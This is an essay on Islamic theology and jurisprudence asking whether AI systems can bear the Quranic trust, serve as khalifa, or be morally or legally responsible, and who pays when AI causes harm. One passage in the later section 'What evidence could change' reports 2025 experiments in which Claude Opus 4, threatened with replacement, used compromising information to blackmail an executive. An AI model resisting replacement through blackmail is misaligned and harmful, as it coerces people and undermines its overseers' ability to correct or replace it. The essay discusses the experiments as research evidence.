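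Two of the 33 papers go further than the rest in considering legal capacity or personality for AI. One sets out three possible positions, in which AI has no capacity, a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or even a capacity to act in certain contexts. It calls for jurists, lawyers and engineers to work on the question together. The law might then recognise an AI system's acts when it manages property or carries out automated contracts, but not acts that require intention and moral awareness. The other paper cautiously proposes artificial legal personality, while keeping religious responsibility with people and institutions.

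The International Islamic Fiqh Academy adopted neither proposal. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) declares the development and use of AI permissible by default, on six conditions that include a lawful purpose, honesty and the protection of rights. It does not rule on whether AI can be a legal person, but recommends "conducting a study on the legal ruling regarding granting AI legal personality".

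The recommendation is modest, but it shows that the Academy did not consider the question closed. If AI's absence from the covenant obviously ruled out every kind of legal personality, there would be little left to study. The Academy does not appear to have published such a study by early December 2026. Malaysia has offered to host the next session, according to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Council of the Academy Concludes its 26th Session*, and the jurists could return to the question there.

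## How writers move from the verses to machines

Theologians and ethicists who now write about AI could cite al-Dabusi's covenant as a reason to place machines outside the trust, but most do not. Instead, they quote a verse about the trust or the human khalifa, explain what it requires of people, and then say that a machine lacks consciousness, intention or a soul. To find out whether the conclusion depends on the verse or on the claim about machines, a reader can remove one and check whether the conclusion still follows.

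### Responsibility that people cannot hand over

Rehman and Khalid (2026), in *Conscience after Code*, stay closer to 33:72 than most. They think AI regulation deals with outward conduct and neglects the conscience of the people who build and use the systems. They quote the verse as the first of five foundations for an Islamic ethics of AI. The other four are the aims of Islamic law, intention, the avoidance of harm, and human oversight that involves real judgment. Their argument about machines goes roughly like this:

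1. God entrusted human beings with responsibility (33:72).
2. Moral responsibility requires intention, answerability, and the ability to restrain oneself when nobody is watching.
3. Only human beings have these in the full moral sense.
4. So AI "cannot inherit the burden of answerability" and must remain an assistant to human conscience.

The verse, 33:72, supports the first premise. The word "only" first appears in the third, which Rehman and Khalid state while answering the objection that they romanticise humans and demonise tools. They call the difference between humans and machines a matter of "moral ontology", meaning that it concerns what kind of being each is. The conclusion would follow from the second and third premises even without the verse. If the third premise were removed, the verse would still support the claim that humans are responsible, but it would not settle whether machines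 can be responsible too.

The word "inherit" makes it easy to miss that one party's responsibility doesn't rule out another's. Suppose the owner of a jewellery shop leaves it in a manager's care, and the manager hires a clerk. If a necklace disappears, the manager still has to answer to the owner for it. Rehman and Khalid are right that a hospital using an AI system to choose treatments likewise can't pass its own trust on to the software. But if the clerk stole the necklace, the clerk is also guilty, even though the manager remains responsible to the owner.

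The argument therefore needs an extra premise to get from "humans were entrusted" to "nothing else can be responsible." One candidate is step 4 of the argument about AI, which makes bearing the trust a condition of moral agency. The other is that every responsible being needs some quality that machines lack. Rehman and Khalid and most of the other writers choose the second.

Rehman and Khalid's best illustration of the missing quality is fasting. Someone who is fasting could eat in secret but refrains out of taqwa, a constant awareness of God. This is close to the reason Abu al-Darda gave for counting the ritual wash as part of the trust. The example also makes the claim about machines more specific, because engineers can compare how a system behaves when it seems to be observed and when it does not. Rehman and Khalid could accept that a system that behaved equally well in both cases had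 shown restraint and still keep their premise, because taqwa is restraint for God's sake.

### From the mind to the heart

Wan Ismail and Berghout begin by asking what is still distinctive about humans if machines can imitate reasoning and simulate empathy. They answer that a human is God's servant and khalifa (vicegerent), and they ground this identity in five faculties: the intellect, the heart, the soul, the self, and fitra, the natural disposition with which God creates people. They had already presented vicegerency as a fundamental principle of the Islamic view of life in *The concept of al-istikhlaf and its importance* (2024).

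In their summary of the argument, the role of khalifa defines what humans are for, and human faculties distinguish people from algorithms. A machine does not qualify because it cannot replicate those faculties. A reader who takes khalifa to mean "successor" could set aside 2:30 and still agree with them about machines. The verse also gives no answer to someone who thinks an algorithm could have an intellect. Their practical conclusion, that Muslims should help shape AI instead of only consuming it, is easier to defend because it requires human responsibility but no particular view of what a machine could become.

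Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, also uses the khalifa verses for human duties. He cites 6:165 to show that people are stewards of creation, and 2:30 to argue that they should develop it in ways that reflect God's compassion, wisdom and justice. His reason for excluding machines comes from other verses. He thinks Muslims have worried too much about what AI does to the human mind, when the Quran locates understanding in the heart (qalb). Verse 7:179 describes those who "have hearts with which they do not understand", and in 26:194 revelation comes down upon Muhammad's heart. AI has no qalb, so Abdelnour considers it "ontologically incapable of true understanding".

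He applies this to whether an AI system could lead prayers. It might recite perfectly, but leading prayer requires intention, awareness of God and humility, which he thinks only a conscious believer can have.

The verses connect understanding with the heart, but they do not specify what a creature needs in order to have one. The first part of 7:179 mentions jinn alongside humans, so on the plain reading jinn, who are made of fire, have hearts too, and a heart need not be an organ of flesh. Abdelnour would probably agree, since he treats the qalb as a moral and spiritual centre. But then the lack of a physical heart in a computer does not show that it lacks a qalb. He needs the further claim, found in neither verse, that God gives such a centre only to certain creatures and that machines are not among them.

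His move from the mind to the heart also makes the argument less vulnerable to progress in AI. If the heart makes humans special, rather than intelligence, a machine can outperform people at everything and still lack the essential quality. Abdelnour finds something similar in the work of Yusuf Çelik, who expects AI to surpass humans in intelligence and power but thinks humans are distinctive because they can respond to God's love through vulnerability and moral struggle. New technology is less likely to refute either position than one that depends on what computers can't yet do, but both are also much harder to check.

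### Taha Abdurrahman's covenants

The Moroccan philosopher Taha Abdurrahman gives the trust a larger role than any of these writers. *Entrustment Ethics and Secularism* (Zatari, 2022), a review of two of his books, describes his project as a faith-based alternative to Western ethics. Abdurrahman grounds this ethics in three covenants that he finds in the Quran. The first, Testimony, makes human beings responsible before God, and the second is Entrustment. *Unlocking the Covenant in the Quran* (2025), a thesis from Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, summarizes his view of the human being as "witness, trustee, and transmitter of divine meaning".

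Ali, Bouzoubaa, Gelli, Hamzi and Khan applied this ethics to AI in 2025. Amaliah, a media platform for Muslim women, describes their work in an article that defends cancelling an event over a poster with AI errors. They argue that legal frameworks alone are not enough for ethics, and they derive responsibilities towards God, knowledge and creation from the trust in 33:72. A company whose chatbot invents sayings of Muhammad would presumably fail in its responsibility towards knowledge, even where no law forbids this.

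The verse could support the argument here. If a covenant with God is what makes anyone an ethical agent, step 4 follows, and a machine without a covenant is not an agent no matter how it behaves. *Unlocking the Covenant in the Quran* comes close to this position when it calls the covenant an "ontological foundation for ethical agency".

This covenant can be the foundation of human agency without being the only possible foundation of agency. A follower of Abdurrahman who wanted to exclude machines would have to add that ethical agency never arises without the covenant, and would then need to explain how jinn came to have duties. Ali and colleagues do not have to address that problem when they ask what people owe to God, to knowledge and to creation.

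The same is true of other work that uses the trust to guide policy. Abu Bakar and colleagues, whose study of amana has the English title *Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur’anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah*, want the trust and ihsan (excellence) to steer AI development towards justice and human dignity. A reader could accept their whole programme and still think a future machine might be a moral agent.

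### A definition without the word "human"

An essay that does not rely on the trust draws the sharpest contrast between human responsibility and machine incapacity. In *What distinguishes humans from AI robots?* (Canopy Forum, 2026), Mariam al-Attar, who writes on moral philosophy and theology, explains that Abd al-Jabbar and other early theologians were less interested in what a human is made of than in what makes someone responsible. For that reason, she says, Abd al-Jabbar preferred to speak of the mukallaf, who is able, knowing, perceiving, living and willing "regardless of his/her ultimate ontological structure".

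This definition lists capacities and does not mention species. Al-Attar nevertheless concludes that moral agency belongs to humans and not to robots, "no matter how useful or advanced they become". That conclusion does not follow from the definition. A robot that lacks these capacities is not a mukallaf, but the definition does not rule out a future robot that has them.

She offers two considerations that might help. The first is that persons have rights that machines lack because persons are vulnerable and have needs. That is a good reason to deny a machine moral standing, but it leaves open whether something without needs could do wrong. The second is that reserving moral agency for humans is no more suspicious than saying that bats use echolocation. But dolphins use echolocation too, and engineers have built sonar, so a trait typical of one kind of creature can also occur elsewhere.

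The word "living" in Abd al-Jabbar's own text is a better candidate for the missing premise. Al-Attar reports that Abd al-Jabbar treated breath, blood and a suitable bodily structure as prerequisites of life. If he was right, a machine made of metal and silicon can't be a mukallaf because it isn't alive, and making it more capable would not change that. The exclusion would then rest on an eleventh-century theory of life, which a Muslim could reject without rejecting either verse.

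### The case for machines with minds

Outright arguments that a machine could be responsible before God are hard to find, at least in English. The nearest is an argument that a machine could have a mind. Doko, in *Islamic Classical Theism and the Prospect of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, contends that a Muslim should be open to AI with genuine mental states, such as understanding or the experience of seeing red. Doko, who teaches at Ibn Haldun University in Istanbul, reasons as follows:

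1. Human beings are entirely physical, and they have mental states.
2. God is not physical, and he has mental states such as knowledge and will.
3. So mental states can occur in at least two very different kinds of being.
4. So what makes something a mental state is its function and not the material it occurs in.

The view in the last step is called functionalism. Doko explains it by contrasting pencils with water. A pencil can be wood, plastic or metal as long as it writes, but water must consist of hydrogen and oxygen. If minds are like pencils, a computer with the right organisation could have a mind.

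Many Muslims would object to the first premise because they believe that a person has a non-physical soul. Doko replies that such a soul would have to add energy to the physical world to steer the brain, and scientists have never observed this. He also argues for the same conclusion from the premise that souls exist. His denial of a separate soul has precedent in Islamic theology. According to al-Attar, most theologians, both Ash'aris and Mu'tazilites, rejected the division into body and soul until the late eleventh century.

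The step from 3 to 4 is weaker. Money can be metal or paper, so no particular material makes something money. But a perfect forgery that every shop accepts is still not real money, because the central bank did not issue it. Similarly, God might give minds to more than one kind of being without giving one to everything that functions as if it had a mind.

Muammar and Azlan (2025) take the opposite view from Doko in *The Question of Intelligence in the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that thinking, conscious machines are impossible. They draw on the American philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, and on al-Ghazali and the Malaysian thinker Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas. In their view, scientists expect machines to think because they wrongly reduce the human mind to neurons. The two sides therefore disagree about what a human mind is, and the verses about the trust and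 the khalifa do not settle that question, since a Muslim can believe that God gave humans the trust whether or not humans are entirely physical.

If Doko is right, writers can't close the gap by claiming that AI can't be conscious. But his conclusion doesn't establish that AI could be morally responsible, since a dog and a one-year-old are both conscious and neither is a mukallaf. His questions for philosophers include who should be punished when an autonomous machine accidentally commits a crime, and how long a prison sentence should be for an AI that thinks at a different speed. Neither of the two papers that considered legal capacity for AI before the Fiqh Academy adopted Resolution 258 proposed making a machine morally responsible.

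### What evidence could change

Some writers exclude machines by combining premises that researchers can investigate, such as whether a system reasons, with premises they can't, such as whether God will judge it. In *The Illusion of Friendship*, an Australian study of people who treat chatbots as friends, Md Zahidul Islam (2026) says that taklif is inseparable from a soul, an intentional will and accountability before God, and cites Quran 91:7–8 and 17:36. He also argues that chatbots can't make intentional choices, because they produce text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word.

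| Claim about AI | Who makes it | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It only predicts likely words | Md Zahidul Islam | Reasoning that reaches results absent from its training data |
| It shows no sign of an inner life | Abbasi | Behaviour that is hard to explain without one, if any behaviour qualifies |
| It has no intention | Rehman and Khalid; *Kalām, Humans and AI* | Planning and choosing, if intention means pursuing a goal; nothing observable, if it means a sincere purpose before God |
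| It has no heart or soul | Abdelnour; Wan Ismail and Berghout | Nothing observable |
| God does not test it | Critical Muslim | Revelation, or a convincing argument from revelation |

The first claim is still broadly right about the mechanism, since language models produce their text piece by piece, but the word "only" has become hard to defend. In July 2025, models from the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score that earned human contestants a gold medal. The organisers set new problems every year, so the models could not simply have copied the answers from their training data.

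These results also count against the statement in *Kalām, Humans and AI* that current systems struggle to generalise beyond their training data. The article itself mentions that AI has proved theorems that humans had failed to prove for decades or centuries. It can still deny that AI has reason in the theological sense, which includes an orientation towards God, because a mathematical proof is not evidence for or against that separate claim.

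The article is also unclear about whether evidence matters. It limits its verdict on AI to "so far", as if a later system might qualify, and even asks whether engineers could program a machine to be oriented towards the divine. Elsewhere it says that the imitation will never amount to the real thing, however impressive it becomes. If that is right, no later system could qualify, and the words "so far" are unnecessary.

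A similar difficulty affects Abbasi's argument in *The Prayer the Machine Cannot Pray*. He builds on al-Ghazali's view that God, not the fire, creates the burning when fire touches cotton, and that what people call laws of nature are God's habits. Abbasi argues that God likewise creates conscious experience when certain things happen in a brain. He thinks God has no such habit with silicon, because computers show no independent sign of an inner life. People with brain damage often describe a gap between seeing an object and recognising it, whereas a program that fails just produces errors.

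Up to this point, Abbasi treats the question as one that evidence could answer. He then discusses 2025 experiments in which Aengus Lynch and other researchers put AI models in simulated workplaces and threatened them with shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it, found compromising information about him, and sent a blackmail email. Models in these tests wrote in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical.

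On the surface, this meets several of Abd al-Jabbar's conditions for a mukallaf. The model could perform the act, had some grasp of what was wrong with it, and did it when it could have done something else. Abbasi answers that the systems were pursuing the goals they had been given and that nobody was there to feel threatened or guilty. He may well be right, since planning does not prove experience. But he treats brain activity and behaviour as signs of consciousness in humans and animals while setting aside comparable evidence in machines, so his premise about God's habit no longer depends on what machines do. The premise also describes only what God usually does, and al-Ghazali's God is free to do otherwise.

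Claims about judgment do not depend on machines' behaviour. Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* describes humans as stewards of the earth and machines as "entities incapable of being tested". This fits 6:165, where God makes people khala'if to test them. If God does not test machines, no machine is a mukallaf, however capable later models become.

The premise that God will not judge a machine is almost the same as the conclusion that it isn't responsible before him, so someone who doubts one will doubt the other. A Muslim can still have good reason to believe the premise, because no known revelation places machines under obligation. A reader who does not accept the Quran gets no reason from it to deny that a machine could do wrong.

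### Whose opinion this is

These writers are not a representative sample of Muslims, and there seems to be no survey of Muslims in general on whether a machine could be morally responsible. Most are academics at institutions in Malaysia, the Gulf, Türkiye, Britain and Australia who write in English for journals, but AbuTaleb and colleagues wrote for the Yaqeen Institute, an American research organisation. People who write about Islam and AI may also be unusually likely to think that the Quran is relevant to machines.

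The Diyanet, Türkiye's state directorate for religious affairs, published *Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion*, which cites 17:70 to describe humans as responsible beings of spirit and body, superior to most creatures because of their intelligence and will. The verse itself does not give that reason. Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* studies contemporary fatwas, the opinions that muftis issue on points of Islamic law, and finds that jurists have usually reasoned about new technologies case by case instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. Fatwas probably reflect the questions ordinary Muslims ask more closely than other sources do, but they too record scholars' answers and not what the people asking believed.

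## Whether the verses confer a status or assign a function

Writers who place machines outside the trust often appeal both to God's appointment of human beings and to something machines lack, such as reason or a soul. These two reasons fit different readings of the verses.

On the status reading, the verses describe a status that God gives people regardless of what they can do. Citizenship often works this way. A baby born to French parents is French before she can speak, and she stays French even if she never votes.

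On the function reading, the verses assign a task, and whoever has the capacities for it and performs it holds the position. For example, if two delegations meet and only the cook speaks both languages, the cook is the interpreter while he translates.

A combined reading is also possible, on which God appoints a being to a task, so capacity is necessary for the position but not sufficient. Judges hold office in roughly this way. Even the best lawyer in the country can't sentence anyone until the state makes her a judge, and the state shouldn't appoint someone who can't follow an argument.

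### The case for a status

Verse 17:70 is the clearest text for the status reading because in it God honours the children of Adam without attaching any condition. The honour therefore belongs to a newborn as much as to a scholar. If it depended on intelligence and will, as the Diyanet article holds, it would be in doubt for people who have little of either.

Verse 17:70, which says that God honoured the children of Adam, mentions neither the trust nor the khalifa. A king can honour all his subjects and employ only some of them, so the honour could extend to everyone even if the trust did not.

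The story of Adam is more directly relevant. God announces the khalifa before Adam has done anything, so Adam can't have earned the position, and God does not change his mind when the angels predict bloodshed. Al-Raghib al-Isfahani, a medieval lexicographer of the Quran, listed four reasons for having a deputy: the person represented is absent, has died, is unable to act, or wants to honour the deputy. He thought God appoints deputies for the last reason, an explanation AL-Naimi (2025) quotes in *The Caliph and Succession in the Light of the Holy Qur'an*. This makes deputyship look like a gift, but al-Raghib says God appointed "his friends" in this way. That phrase normally means the devout, although the verses he cites address people more generally.

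An appointment made in advance also doesn't show that the position is independent of the work. A school can name a headteacher in March and still expect her to run the school from September.

Aryan and Mostashreq defend the status reading in its strongest form. They hold that God grants vicegerency "in an ontological and inherent manner", which makes humans a higher kind of being than other creatures. But their evidence is Adam's knowledge of the names and a deputy's resemblance to God, which again ties vicegerency to capacities. They also rely heavily on the Iranian exegete Javadi Amoli, who holds that deputyship has degrees and that the complete deputyship of 2:30 belongs only to the perfect human. Most people would then hold the rank only in part, which is not much like holding a nationality.

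### The case for a task

In both 6:165 and 10:14, God makes people khala'if to test their conduct. God punishes people or shows them mercy in 33:73 according to how they respond to the trust.

AL-Naimi, who teaches exegesis at Qatar University, concludes from 33:72 that the human position on earth is an obligation and not an honour. Exegetes who asked what God's deputy is supposed to do generally named specific tasks. Some said judging fairly between people, as David did, and others said cultivating the earth by planting, building and digging canals. Al-Baydawi, a thirteenth-century exegete, named four tasks: establishing justice, cultivating the earth, managing people's affairs and perfecting their souls. Aryan and Mostashreq, who collected these answers, reject them as too narrow. They prefer a modern view that the deputyship covers both nature and law, in every matter God has not reserved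 for himself.

In an interview for a University of Oxford podcast, the political theorist Andrew March describes a similar approach in premodern ethics. He says that Muslim ethicists adopted Aristotle's question about the function of a human being and answered that it was to worship God, make the earth flourish and be God's caliph. An individual could aspire to be God's caliph by becoming morally better, which would make no sense if everyone already held that position in full from birth.

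These texts are good evidence of what the position is for, but weaker evidence of how anyone comes to hold it. God may test people's conduct and still decide whom to test, just as a driving test measures ability but a skilled driver who never registered for it does not get a licence.

### Whether a wrongdoer is still khalifa

If a person holds the position only while performing the task, a thief loses it by stealing. An essay on islam.wiki takes a similar view. It describes a trust as revocable and conditional on performance, and concludes that an unjust ruler has forfeited his status as trustee.

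Taken strictly, this view would excuse a wrongdoer's later sins, because a man who had lost the trust would have none left to betray. Yet in Islamic belief he must still pray, and he sins again if he steals again.

Mawdudi has a better answer in Alim's *Surah 24. An-Nur*, commenting on God's promise to believers in 24:55. He argues that the Quran uses khilafa in three senses, one of which is the replacement of one ruling nation by another. In the widest sense, it means holding authority that God has delegated, and the whole human race is God's khalifa. In a narrower sense, it means using that authority according to God's law. Only a righteous believer is khalifa in this sense, and Mawdudi calls a sinner "a rebel against Allah".

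The word "rebel" is helpful because a person can rebel only against an authority he is under. The thief keeps the delegated authority that makes him answerable, but he loses the title that belongs to people who use that authority well.

AL-Naimi makes a similar distinction in different terms. She says that God can appoint a khalifa directly, as he appointed Adam and David, and does not always set conditions. She reserves istikhlaf for the process by which a people gains power. This process depends on faith and good deeds, and nations that lack them lose their place to others. Her discussion of David also suggests that a fault need not end an individual's appointment. In 38:26 God calls David a khalifa just after David repents, and the Ottoman exegete Abu al-Su'ud took this to show that David's standing had not changed.

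Defenders of the function reading can answer this objection by saying that the position belongs to anyone who has the capacities for the task and is therefore obliged to perform it, whether or not he does. This version is also more useful for the argument about AI, because that argument concerns who can do wrong as well as who can do right.

On this version, a machine's good results count only as evidence of its capacities. Mawdudi makes a related point about nations when he attacks interpreters who take worldly power as proof of true faith. He argues that they would have to define virtue as the effective use of physical laws and apply God's promise to America and Russia. A machine could also use physical laws effectively without understanding what it owed to anyone.

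### Infants and people who cannot reason

The function reading has more trouble with people who lack the capacities. A newborn cannot understand a duty, some people with severe cognitive disabilities never learn to, and some people with dementia lose the ability. If bearing the trust requires these capacities, none of these people bear it.

One reply is to accept this. AL-Naimi reports several explanations by al-Maturidi, a tenth-century theologian, of the verse in which God says he created jinn and humans only to worship him (51:56). In one, al-Maturidi exempts children and the insane because they are under no obligation. Nobody blames a baby for missing the dawn prayer, so it seems reasonable that she does not yet bear a trust consisting of such duties. She is still one of the children of Adam whom God honoured, and other people owe her care.

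This reply is good if the trust is an obligation. It is much less attractive to a writer who also bases human dignity on the trust, because it would imply that a person with advanced dementia loses their dignity when they lose their duties.

Another reply appeals to the kind of creature a person is. Al-Maturidi mentions a reading of 51:56 on which God made jinn and humans, unlike other creatures, in a form suited to obligation. An infant has that form but cannot use it yet, and a woman with a lifelong disability that prevents her from using it never will. If she bears the trust because she belongs to a kind that can normally use that form, her own capacities no longer matter, and the function reading becomes very similar to the status reading.

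The status reading includes all these people from the start, as al-Dabusi's theory includes infants. But its defenders must still appeal to capacities to explain why an adult can sin and a baby can't. So they can make the status a condition of moral agency, as step 4 of the argument about AI requires, but not the only one.

### The same dispute about the image of God

Christians have had a similar dispute about Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes humankind in his image. Sayari, Mamat and Hasbullah describe three main approaches in *Imago Dei* (2020). On the substantive approach, the image is something in human nature, such as reason. On the functional approach, it is the task of ruling the earth for God. On the relational approach, it is a relationship with God and with other people.

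A substantive view can exclude people just as a functional one can. According to Sayari and colleagues, Thomas Aquinas thought that a being without an intelligent mind is not the image of God. The twentieth-century Protestant theologian Karl Barth took the image to be a relationship that God gives and human beings never lose, a view much closer to the status reading.

Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, made a distinction similar to Mawdudi's. He took the image of God to be reason and free will, and the likeness to be a life of the Spirit, which humans lost in the Fall and which grace restores. A sinner can therefore lack the likeness and still have the reason and free will that make him responsible.

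Aryan and Mostashreq think the Old Testament treats representing God mainly as a duty, while the Quran makes it a status. Schmidt and Lala (2025), in *Theological Anthropology*, partly agree about Genesis. They report that biblical scholars now interpret the image of God as a function, with every human being serving as God's steward. Ancient Near Eastern peoples had described kings in such terms, and Genesis extended the idea to everyone. Schmidt and Lala attribute the older Christian emphasis on rational superiority to Greek and Roman philosophy.

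Sayari and colleagues' account of Ibn Arabi doesn't fit the contrast between Islam as teaching status and the Bible as teaching duty. He gave humans a special rank, which they reach only by fulfilling the stewardship God has given them. Sayari and colleagues also connect his idea of vicegerency with the functional approach, and his Perfect Man with the substantive one. At least one major Muslim thinker therefore made human rank depend on what people do, so the contrast can't settle the meaning of khalifa.

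### The combined reading

The combined reading fits several details that are hard to explain under the other two. God announces Adam's appointment before teaching him the names, and mentions David's before telling him to judge, so in both passages the appointment comes before the ability or the work. Wan Ismail and Berghout come close to this reading when they call vicegerency an "honorable responsibility" that humans willingly undertook, since the phrase describes both an honour and a job.

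The combined reading also deals well with the difficult human cases. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and his mother governed for him as regent. Similarly, God may have appointed infants because they are human, although they cannot take up the task yet. A person who never becomes able to take it up has not failed at anything. A thief is both appointed and able, so he remains answerable.

No verse sets out the two conditions together, so this reading is an inference from passages that mention an appointment in one place and a capacity or a test in another. It still seems the best of the three, because the status reading gives little weight to the purpose that God states in 6:165 and 10:14, and the function reading gives little weight to God's role in making the appointment.

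### What follows for capable machines

The status reading excludes AI from moral agency no matter how capable it becomes. Advances in AI therefore can't undermine the exclusion, but nobody can use the status to predict what AI will be able to do.

*An Exploration into the Nature of the Making of Human and Artificial Intelligence* shows how easily status and function can be confused. It argues that a considerable gap between human and artificial intelligence will remain, even in the long term. It bases human intelligence on the ability to manipulate cultural symbols, and says that the Quran attributes the uniqueness of this ability to a decision by God. If God decided to honour humans, nothing a machine does could contradict that. But if he decided that only humans would be able to manipulate symbols, people can test the claim against AI systems, which now translate poetry and write legal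 arguments. A defender could reply that machines do this without understanding, but then understanding is what makes humans unique, and the argument has to show that machines can't have it.

The function reading carries the opposite risk. According to Yusuf Çelik's *Answering Divine Love* (2023), premodern Sunni exegetes held that knowledge and stewardship make humans distinctive. Çelik calls both "brittle" because he expects them to stop distinguishing humans once there is an artificial superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than people.

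A more capable AI would threaten human stewardship only if humans hold it because they are the most capable candidates. If the verses confer a status, either alone or together with a function, a superintelligence could manage the earth much better than humans without becoming God's khalifa, just as an heir keeps her inheritance when a cleverer cousin is born.

Çelik's own proposal, that humans are distinctive in how they can respond to God's love, does not permanently exclude machines either. He says a superintelligence would already respond to that love in part, but to respond as fully as humans can, it would need to come closer to human fragility and to virtues that seem illogical. This demanding condition concerns what the machine is like and does not require it to be human.

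### A system that allocates hospital beds

Suppose a hospital has twelve intensive care beds and fifteen patients who need one. An AI system ranks the patients by how much a bed would improve their chances of survival, and gives the doctors its reasons. It later discovers that it has been underestimating the chances of patients on dialysis, so it tells the doctors and changes the ranking. Then the hospital's director orders it to give the last bed to a wealthy donor instead of a bus driver who needs it more. The system refuses and explains that the order is unjust.

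On the status reading, the system does not bear the trust, because it is not human. The director does, and so does an unconscious patient. The verdict on the system would be the same if it ranked patients badly or were proved conscious. Only evidence that God had given the system, or things like it, the same status could change that verdict. The doctors still have good reason to follow the ranking if it is accurate, since its accuracy does not depend on the system's status.

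The refusal matters on the function reading because the system did part of what God told David to do, by judging fairly and not giving way to someone's desires. Abd al-Jabbar's conditions for a mukallaf, as al-Attar presents them in her Canopy Forum essay, include moral knowledge, understanding an ethical judgment, and the ability to choose an action and carry it out. If the system understood why the order was unjust and could have obeyed it, a function reader has a strong reason to say that it bears at least this part of the trust.

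Engineers could test that verdict by giving the system hundreds of similar orders, including some in which the donor is the patient who most needs the bed. If it refused those too, it would probably be reacting to the mention of a donor rather than to injustice. They might also find that a fixed rule blocked every order from the director. The system could not then have obeyed, which would make it more like a locked safe than a trustee. Either finding would change the verdict to no.

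A reader who thinks the verses assign a function, and that the function includes worship, must also require the system to be capable of worship. Passing every test about hospital beds would not show this capacity. Requiring the system to actually worship God would be too strict, since an atheist doctor does not worship him but, in Islamic belief, still has a duty to.

On the combined reading, the system does not bear the trust even if it has all the capacities, because nothing shows that God appointed it. Al-Shinqiti reads 33:72 literally, so that the mountains understood the offer and chose well without taking on the obligation, and the system would be in a similar position. This conclusion would change if there were revelation that covered such machines, or a convincing argument that existing revelation covers them.

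One such argument could start from another of al-Maturidi's explanations of 51:56. He says that God gave jinn and humans the power of discernment to test them, since it would not be wise to leave them without a purpose. If wisdom requires such a test for every being with discernment, and the hospital system has discernment, then God has presumably placed it under obligation too, and its discernment would be evidence of that appointment.

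A defender of the combined reading can answer that al-Maturidi was explaining why God obliged the two kinds of creature the verse names, not offering a way to discover a third. The answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why wisdom would require a test for one being with discernment and not for another. Without such an explanation, the combined reading could lead to the same verdict as the function reading.

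## Whether AI is a tool of human stewardship

If an AI system does not bear the trust, the usual Muslim view is that it belongs among the things God has put at people's disposal, and that the people who make and use it are responsible for what it does. The Quran supports the first claim, though less fully than it may seem. The second comes from the law on who pays for damage.

### What God has made serviceable

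The Quranic idea behind the first half is taskhir, God's making things serviceable to people. In 14:32–33 he does this with ships, which sail the sea by his command, and with rivers, the sun and moon, and night and day. Verses 31:20 and 45:13 extend it to whatever is in the heavens and on the earth. So even a reader who takes khalifa in 2:30 to mean only "successor" can still find permission in the Quran to use the world.

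Ships are the most useful example for AI because people build them. If taskhir covers something a carpenter designed, it shouldn't exclude a language model just because engineers designed it.

However, God can make something serviceable to humans without giving them control over it. People benefit from the sun because God arranged things that way, but nobody steers it. Just after the list, verse 14:34 describes the human being as unjust and ungrateful, using the same word for "unjust", zalum, as 33:72.

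A bigger difficulty is that God also makes moral agents serviceable (taskhir). In 38:36–38 he puts the wind at Solomon's service, along with devils who build and dive for him. In 34:12 jinn work for Solomon, and God threatens with the blaze any who turn aside from his command. These workers served Solomon while remaining answerable to God. Taskhir gives a Muslim permission to use AI and a reason to be grateful for it, but even if it covers AI completely, another argument is needed to show that AI is only a tool.

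### Liability and sin

In their paper for the Yaqeen Institute, AbuTaleb and colleagues start from daman, the duty to make good a loss, which jurists distinguish from guilt before God. A person can incur either without the other, or both. A man who rolls over in his sleep and breaks his host's lamp owes its price but has not sinned. An engineer who knowingly releases software that will overcharge customers has sinned, but she owes nothing if a colleague catches the fault before anyone pays.

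The law of daman treats direct and indirect causers of harm differently. A direct causer (mubashir) pays for the harm his act does, even if the act was permissible. An indirect initiator (mutasabbib) pays only if his act was impermissible and its connection to the harm is firmly established. If both are involved, the direct causer normally pays, unless the harm can't reasonably be traced to him.

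In the textbook example, a man digs a well in a public road, where he has no right to dig. He must pay for a donkey that wanders in and dies, but if a passer-by pushes the donkey in, the passer-by must pay instead.

Jurists also discussed who is liable when the nearest cause of a harm is not a person. In *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, Farhan (2025), a Jordanian mufti, contrasts such a case with one in which the nearest cause is a person. If a man throws another off a height and a third man cuts the victim in two with a sword as he falls, the swordsman is liable. If a man throws someone into deep water and a whale swallows him, the thrower is liable, because a whale can't be held liable. Farhan compares AI to the whale, since AI has neither legal capacity nor duties to God.

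AbuTaleb and colleagues also conclude that an AI model can be neither a direct causer nor an indirect initiator. They reason that both categories apply only to a mukallaf, and that AI is a tool because it has no sentience, will or moral agency.

This reasoning assumes that AI is not a moral agent, so it can't also be evidence for that conclusion. The claim about the mukallaf is doubtful too. A one-year-old is not a mukallaf, yet Hanafi jurists held that she owes the price of a jar she breaks. Farhan quotes a provision of Jordan's Civil Code that makes whoever does harm pay for it "even if he lacks discernment". A better reason not to make a program pay is that it owns nothing unless the law gives it legal personality, whereas an infant can pay out of an inheritance.

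Earlier in their paper, AbuTaleb and colleagues are also more cautious, telling jurists to consider how autonomous a system is, how predictable its outputs are, whether its behaviour changes as it learns, and whether it can do things its programmer neither intended nor could foresee. These are the right questions, but AbuTaleb and colleagues don't work through them when they call AI a tool in the section on liability.

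### Ten thousand dinars

Suppose a dental clinic in Amman gives a professional buyer, Rana, 10,000 dinars to buy an X-ray machine. She uses an AI purchasing agent, a program that compares offers, picks a seller and pays. A procurement company runs the service with software from a developer. The program spends all of the money on a custom-built X-ray machine for horses, which nobody will take back or buy.

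In the first case, Rana typed the wrong product code. Before paying, the program showed her a picture of the horse machine and asked her to confirm, and she clicked "yes" without looking. She is the direct causer, because the program did what she told it to, as a printer would. She owes the clinic 10,000 dinars. Mistyping a code is not a sin, although carelessness with a client's money may be. The company and the developer did nothing impermissible, so they owe nothing.

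Now suppose that Rana typed the right code. The developer had warned the company that the program sometimes confused similar products and that a person should approve any purchase over 500 dinars. The company switched off the approval step to make the service faster and told nobody. The program then ordered the horse machine.

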